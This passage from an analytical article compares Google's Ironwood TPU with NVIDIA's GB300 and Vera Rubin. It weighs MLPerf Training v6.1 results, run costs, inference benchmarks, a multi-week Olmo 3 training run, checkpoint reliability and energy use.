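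A comparison with GB300 has to be indirect. On 64 GPUs, NVIDIA found Vera Rubin 1.4 times as fast as GB300 on this test. If the same ratio held on 1,024 GPUs, GB300 would need about 15,000 chip-minutes, roughly 30% more than Ironwood used. Some of that difference would come from the larger system. At 640 chips, GB300 would match Ironwood if its scaling efficiency from 640 to 1,024 chips was 77%, so the two could easily be level, and Ironwood may even be slightly ahead.

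Ironwood may do better here than in pretraining partly because of its memory, which matters more when a model generates attempts. In its slides on the chip, Google describes this memory as optimized for serving "thinking models", which do similar work. The time spent running the model's code on ordinary processors also narrows the differences between accelerators.

Chance could also explain an 8% gap, given how far Ironwood's run overshot the target accuracy. If the system checked accuracy every two minutes, for example, up to 11% of the measured time could have come after the model reached the target. Vera Rubin's time could include a similar delay.

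Google's five reinforcement learning entries on GB200 and GB300 could provide a better comparison because Google would have run both kinds of chip under the same rules, which would remove some of the differences in engineering skill and effort. The entries would still be useful only if their system sizes were close to 640 GPUs.

### Differences that a chip count hides

Two systems with the same number of chips may contain different amounts of hardware. If a manufacturer packaged two chips together and sold them as one, its chip-minutes would halve, although the hardware would be no faster or cheaper. Ironwood and GB300 each have two compute dies, but GB300 has 288 GB of memory and Ironwood has 192 GiB (about 206 GB).

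Ranking chips by energy instead of chip-minutes can also change the order. In June, the British benchmarking company KRAI ran Llama 2 70B LoRA on equal numbers of two related NVIDIA chips, GH200 and H200. GH200 took 30% to 35% longer but drew about 510 watts, compared with 700 for H200. That works out to 2% to 5% less energy for the same job, so a data center with a fixed electricity supply might prefer GH200.

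Ironwood's 13,900 chip-minutes would cost the same as GB300's 8,200 if an Ironwood chip cost 41% less per minute. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) found up to 50% better performance per dollar for Ironwood than for NVIDIA's B200 and B300, but in inference rather than training.

Number formats probably matter less on DeepSeek-V3 than on the suite's other language tests, since an eight-bit format was enough for the June record. Google did not enter TPUs in the tests where NVIDIA is known to have gained from four-bit arithmetic, so the measured comparison may leave out one of NVIDIA's larger advantages.

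Future software improvements could favour either company. NVIDIA had already entered GB300 systems in two earlier rounds, while v6.1 was Ironwood's first. New entrants often find large improvements, and Google's engineers may not yet have removed the most obvious delays. But Google has trained its own models on TPUs for years, so its software is not necessarily new. NVIDIA also kept finding improvements after several rounds, including a gain of more than 8% on DeepSeek-V3 from combining separate operations and giving the GPU full control of each step.

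### NVIDIA's "sweep" and Google "keeping pace"

Koparkar wrote that NVIDIA "swept every MLPerf Training v6.1 benchmark". This is correct by MLPerf's own measure, and it matters to a customer who needs the shortest possible run, regardless of the number of chips.

The sweep is weaker evidence about individual chips. On DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA's winning system was 1.23 times as fast as Google's but had 1.25 times as many chips, which is enough to explain the win. On reinforcement learning, Vera Rubin was 1.73 times as fast with 1.6 times as many chips, so most of that lead also came from the extra chips.

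NVIDIA made a stronger claim in June, saying it had the highest performance per accelerator on every test as well as the fastest times. That round included no TPU results. For v6.1, NVIDIA published per-GPU comparisons between Vera Rubin and its own GB300. Ironwood's results are consistent with Vera Rubin leading per chip on both shared tests, but they don't support the same claim for GB300 in very large systems training DeepSeek-V3.

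Schilling's headline that Google was keeping pace is fair if it refers to GB300 at that scale, but too generous if it refers to NVIDIA's newest chip. NVIDIA says customers can already rent Vera Rubin systems, so roughly matching GB300 does not make Ironwood equal to the best GPU available to them. Google also has a newer TPU generation, including the TPUv8i that SemiAnalysis discusses, but all of Google's TPU results in v6.1 used Ironwood.

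It is fairly clear that Google has nevertheless narrowed the gap with NVIDIA since 2024. In Freund's figures, Blackwell was 4.2 times as fast as Trillium per chip and 2.1 times as fast per die. GB300 is an estimated 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as Ironwood on small systems training DeepSeek-V3, whether measured per chip or per die, and its lead nearly disappears at 8,192 chips. The tests differ, so the size of Google's improvement is uncertain.

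## Price, power and long training runs

MLPerf Training measures how long a run takes but not what it costs. A buyer can work out the cost from the number of chips, the time and an hourly price:

cost of a run = number of chips × minutes ÷ 60 × price per chip-hour

The price is hard to determine because it depends heavily on the contract. Pump's *Google Cloud TPU* lists Google's older TPU v5p chip at $4.20 an hour on demand and $1.89 with a three-year commitment. Spheron (2026), a GPU rental company, charged $9.36 an hour for an NVIDIA B200 in July 2026, or about $5.34 for "spot" capacity, which the provider can usually take back at short notice.

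The research firm SemiAnalysis instead estimates the total cost of ownership, which spreads the purchase price and running costs over a chip's working life. Its *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* gives $1.73 an hour for a B200 and $2.31 for a GB300. Its *Internal vs external TCO* gives $1.03 for Ironwood, but that is Google's own cost, and a customer also pays Google's profit margin. The firm's test results imply about $1.21 for a large company that buys the chips.

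With these prices, the DeepSeek-V3 runs cost:

| System | Chip-hours | Price per chip-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 Ironwood | 232 | $1.21 | $281 |
| 1,024 GB300 | 137 | $2.31 | $317 |
| 10,240 GB300 | 236 | $2.31 | $544 |

Ironwood's run cost 11% less than the 1,024-GPU run, even though the larger system lost more time to communication. The Ironwood run cost about half as much as NVIDIA's 10,240-GPU run. Google's smallest Ironwood system, which used an estimated 10,100 to 12,400 chip-minutes, would have cost $204 to $250. GB300 is probably faster on small systems, but Ironwood seems cheaper for this job.

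The 11% gap would disappear if Ironwood's true cost were $1.36 an hour. SemiAnalysis sells its full cost model to subscribers, so most readers can't check the inputs.

Vera Rubin used only 71 chip-hours on DeepSeek-V3, so it would be cheaper than the smallest Ironwood system if each chip cost less than about $2.90 to $3.50 an hour. That seems possible for a chip one generation after the GB300, which costs $2.31 an hour. On the reinforcement learning test, Ironwood's run cost $233, and Vera Rubin would be cheaper only if each chip cost less than $1.31 an hour. That is very unlikely, so Ironwood was probably cheaper on that test.

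Companies that rent chips need to compare costs using their own price quotes. Google Cloud's *SKU Groups* lists on-demand Ironwood in several locations, including Columbus, London and Phoenix. The 8,192-chip Ironwood run would cost less than the 1,024-GPU run if Ironwood's hourly price were below 59% of GB300's (137 ÷ 232).

### Tests of Ironwood running a model

SemiAnalysis published the first independent tests of Ironwood on its InferenceX benchmark in September 2026. The tests compared the cost of running a trained model, rather than training one, on Ironwood and on NVIDIA's B200 and B300. All the chips ran Qwen3.5 397B, which MLPerf also uses for reinforcement learning, in the eight-bit format FP8.

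Most of the tests used requests with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. SemiAnalysis measured how many tokens each chip processed per second at a given speed per user, then divided by the chip's hourly cost. Serving more users at once lets a chip process more tokens per second but slows each user's answer, so the results form a curve across user speeds.

The headline figure of up to 50% better performance per dollar comes from the slow end of that curve, at 20 tokens per second for each user. At that speed, Ironwood processed 9,364 tokens per second, 5% more than a B200. Almost all of its advantage came from its lower price. At $1.21 against $1.73, Ironwood would deliver 1.43 times the performance per dollar if the chips were equally fast, and the extra 5% raises that to 1.50. Compared with the more expensive B300, Ironwood's performance per dollar was 96% better at the same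 speed per user.

At 100 tokens per second for each user, Ironwood cost $0.181 per million tokens, compared with $0.222 for B200 and $0.276 for B300. NVIDIA's chips were faster over most of the curve, and B200 was cheaper on a small part of it. Ironwood's users also waited longer for an answer to begin. With 256 requests in progress, the average wait was 5.4 seconds on Ironwood, compared with 3.75 on B200 and 2.4 on B300.

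The tests used Google software that was still in private beta, and Google's engineers had spent hundreds of hours tuning it for this model. Customers with other models might have seen worse results in September. NVIDIA's chips also keep the lead when they use four-bit numbers, although SemiAnalysis considers that comparison unfair because the lower precision reduces the quality of the answers.

SemiAnalysis called its comparison of Ironwood with GB300 racks "apples to bananas". The GB300 system used disaggregated serving, in which one group of chips reads the prompts and another writes the answers, so engineers can tune each group for its job. Google's software for outside customers did not yet do this well, so each group of Ironwood chips did both jobs.

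GB300 was about 30% better per dollar at medium response times, while Ironwood was competitive at short and long ones. But this comparison used Google's own cost of $1.03 for Ironwood. At $1.21, GB300's advantage would have been about 50%.

### Agent workloads in November

By November, Ironwood could use disaggregated serving too. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports results from AgentX, SemiAnalysis' benchmark for agents. An agent session can include hundreds of turns, and each turn repeats most of the earlier text, so a good system stores its calculations for that text instead of redoing them.

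| Model | Ironwood's tokens per dollar |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | Better than GB300 in eight-bit arithmetic at every speed, and about level with GB300 in four-bit |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.2 to 2.7 times those of B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X in eight-bit arithmetic, but worse than NVIDIA's chips in four-bit |
| Kimi K3 | Competitive with GB300, and 1.15 to 2.5 times those of GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X |
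| Muse Spark Open | Competitive with NVIDIA's GPUs |

These rankings may not last, because both companies are still improving their software. According to Shan and colleagues, NVIDIA had a team work nights and weekends to respond to the Qwen3.5 result. NVIDIA's first new four-bit entry was still 1.64 times worse per dollar than Ironwood over most of the curve, but Shan and colleagues think NVIDIA could regain a slight lead.

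None of this shows that Ironwood is cheaper for pretraining, which depends more on arithmetic speed and less on memory speed than generating text does.

The tests are more relevant to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own attempts. They support the MLPerf results, in which Ironwood came much closer to Vera Rubin on reinforcement learning than on DeepSeek-V3.

### A training run that lasted weeks

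Amirkhanyan and other Google engineers published a much longer test of Ironwood in September 2026. They repeated the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B, a dense language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 had released its data, code and training logs, so the engineers could compare their run with the original, which used GPUs.

The engineers started from Ai2's initial parameters and trained on about 5.93 trillion tokens over 1.41 million steps. The loss followed Ai2's published curve throughout and finished at the same level. By testing the model on text held back from training, they discovered that a fault in the data software had let it memorize text, which at one point made it seem to be doing better than Ai2's model.

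Google's headline figure for the project is 57.4% model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' theoretical computing power that went into useful work:

MFU = operations per token × tokens per second per chip ÷ peak operations per second

Training a dense model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or 42 billion for a model with 7 billion parameters. Calculations that the software repeats to save memory don't count as useful.

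The 57.4% came from the second stage of training, on TPU v5p. Ironwood handled the first and much longer stage and reached 44.5%, but of a far higher peak. If that peak is five times v5p's in 16-bit arithmetic, Ironwood did nearly four times as much useful work per chip (5 × 44.5 ÷ 57.4).

Part of Ironwood's shortfall came from the model's shape. Ironwood multiplies matrices in blocks 256 numbers wide, but Olmo 3's attention uses pieces only 128 wide, which leave half of each block empty. TPU v5p's blocks are 128 wide, so the pieces fit exactly. In a side experiment with pieces 256 wide, Ironwood trained 12.4% faster, and the loss matched the original's over the 120 billion tokens tested.

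Amirkhanyan and colleagues describe the run as "multi-week", and its MFU allows a rough estimate of its size. If Ironwood's 16-bit peak is about 2,300 trillion operations per second, an MFU of 44.5% gives about 24,000 tokens per second per chip. The first stage would then have taken about 68,000 chip-hours, nearly 300 times as many as the 1.70-minute MLPerf run. At $1.21 per chip-hour, that would cost about $82,000. A run of two to four weeks would have needed an average of 100 to 200 chips, compared with 8,192 in the MLPerf run.

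### Failures, checkpoints and restarts

During a training run of several weeks, some hardware is likely to fail. The chips combine their gradients at every step, so one broken chip can stop all the others. To avoid starting over, engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and everything else needed to continue. After a failure, they replace the broken part, load the last checkpoint and repeat the steps taken since it was saved.

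A machine failed during the second stage of the Olmo 3 run, and the system repeated 127 steps after restarting. The logged loss at each repeated step matched the original value to three decimal places, which is good evidence that the checkpoint had saved everything that mattered.

A bigger disruption came around step 1.05 million of the first stage, when the team lost three-quarters of its chips. The run continued on the rest. Each chip's speed changed by less than 1%, so the whole system was a quarter as fast. If the system had stayed that size, the last 360,000 steps would have taken 37% longer than the first 1.05 million.

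A short benchmark reveals little about reliability. Suppose, for illustration, that each chip fails once every five years on average. A system of 8,192 chips would then have a failure about every 5.3 hours. A 1.70-minute run would have only a 0.5% chance of a failure, but a three-week run would have about 94 failures.

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work lost in a failure but takes time from training. If the system pauses for *C* minutes to save and fails every *M* minutes on average, the best interval between checkpoints is roughly:

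√(2 × *C* × *M*)

If saving a checkpoint takes one minute and a failure occurs every 321 minutes, the best interval between saves is about 25 minutes. Saving would then take about 4% of the time and repeating lost work another 4%. Ten-minute restarts would add 3%, for a total loss of about 11%. A system that was 5% faster in MLPerf could easily be slower over a month if it failed more often or took longer to restart.

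Both companies have ways to limit these losses. According to SemiAnalysis, Google's optical switches can route around a dead chip in seconds. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* describes software that detects slow machines before they delay the rest and resumes training from a recent checkpoint after a failure. It also says Spectrum-X, NVIDIA's Ethernet network, reroutes traffic around failed links in milliseconds. MLPerf Training doesn't test any of these features, so a buyer would have to ask for failure records from real runs to judge them.

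### Energy

MLPerf Training has let entrants measure energy use since its v4.0 round in June 2024. *Congratulations to MLPerf Training on new benchmarks, results and power measurement* (Kanter, 2024) announced the suite's first energy results that month. Measuring energy is optional, as AIwire (2024) noted, and few companies have done it. Dell submitted its first training results with power measurements in November 2024, and IEEE Spectrum reported that Lenovo was the only company to include any in June 2025.

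It is unclear whether any entrant measured energy in v6.1. NVIDIA announced on the same day that Vera Rubin had improved throughput per watt more than tenfold over the previous generation, but that figure came from MLPerf Endpoints, not MLPerf Training.

*MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Raghunath Rajan and colleagues, 2024) explains that ordinary power meters are impractical for systems with more than 10,000 GPUs. MLPerf's method combines readings from sensors in the servers with estimates for the network switches. The switches are harder to account for because cloud companies often don't want competitors to know how their networks are arranged. The power used for liquid cooling is also hard to account for, because one cooling plant may serve many jobs at once.

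The largest system with a reported measurement drew up to 500 kilowatts. Tschand and colleagues estimated that the largest unmeasured systems drew around 10 megawatts, 20 times as much.

Multiplying a machine's rated power by its running time is a poor substitute for measuring its energy use. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) tested a GPU server with a rated maximum of 10.2 kilowatts. The server typically drew 7.9 kilowatts when training a Llama model, so the rating would have overstated its energy use by 29%.

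Faster runs can also use much more energy. Firmus, which cools its servers in liquid, submitted power measurements to the v4.0 round and describes them in *Global leadership*. MLCommons reviewed the server measurements but not the company's estimates for the whole data center. By those estimates, Firmus used 3.6 kilowatt-hours to fine-tune Llama 2 70B on 8 GPUs, 6.2 on 64 and 14.0 on 512, almost four times as much as on 8.

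In the announcement that insideHPC covered, Google called Ironwood its "most powerful and energy-efficient custom silicon to date", which compares it only with Google's own earlier chips. AlgeriaTech's *The Chip That Breaks the 4,600 Teraflop Barrier* gives the power of a full superpod of 9,216 chips as roughly 10 megawatts, or about 1.1 kilowatts per chip. The article is a weak source for this figure, so it is only a rough guide.

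At that rate, the 1.70-minute run on 8,192 chips would have used about 250 kilowatt-hours. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost $25, about a tenth of the run's estimated cost.
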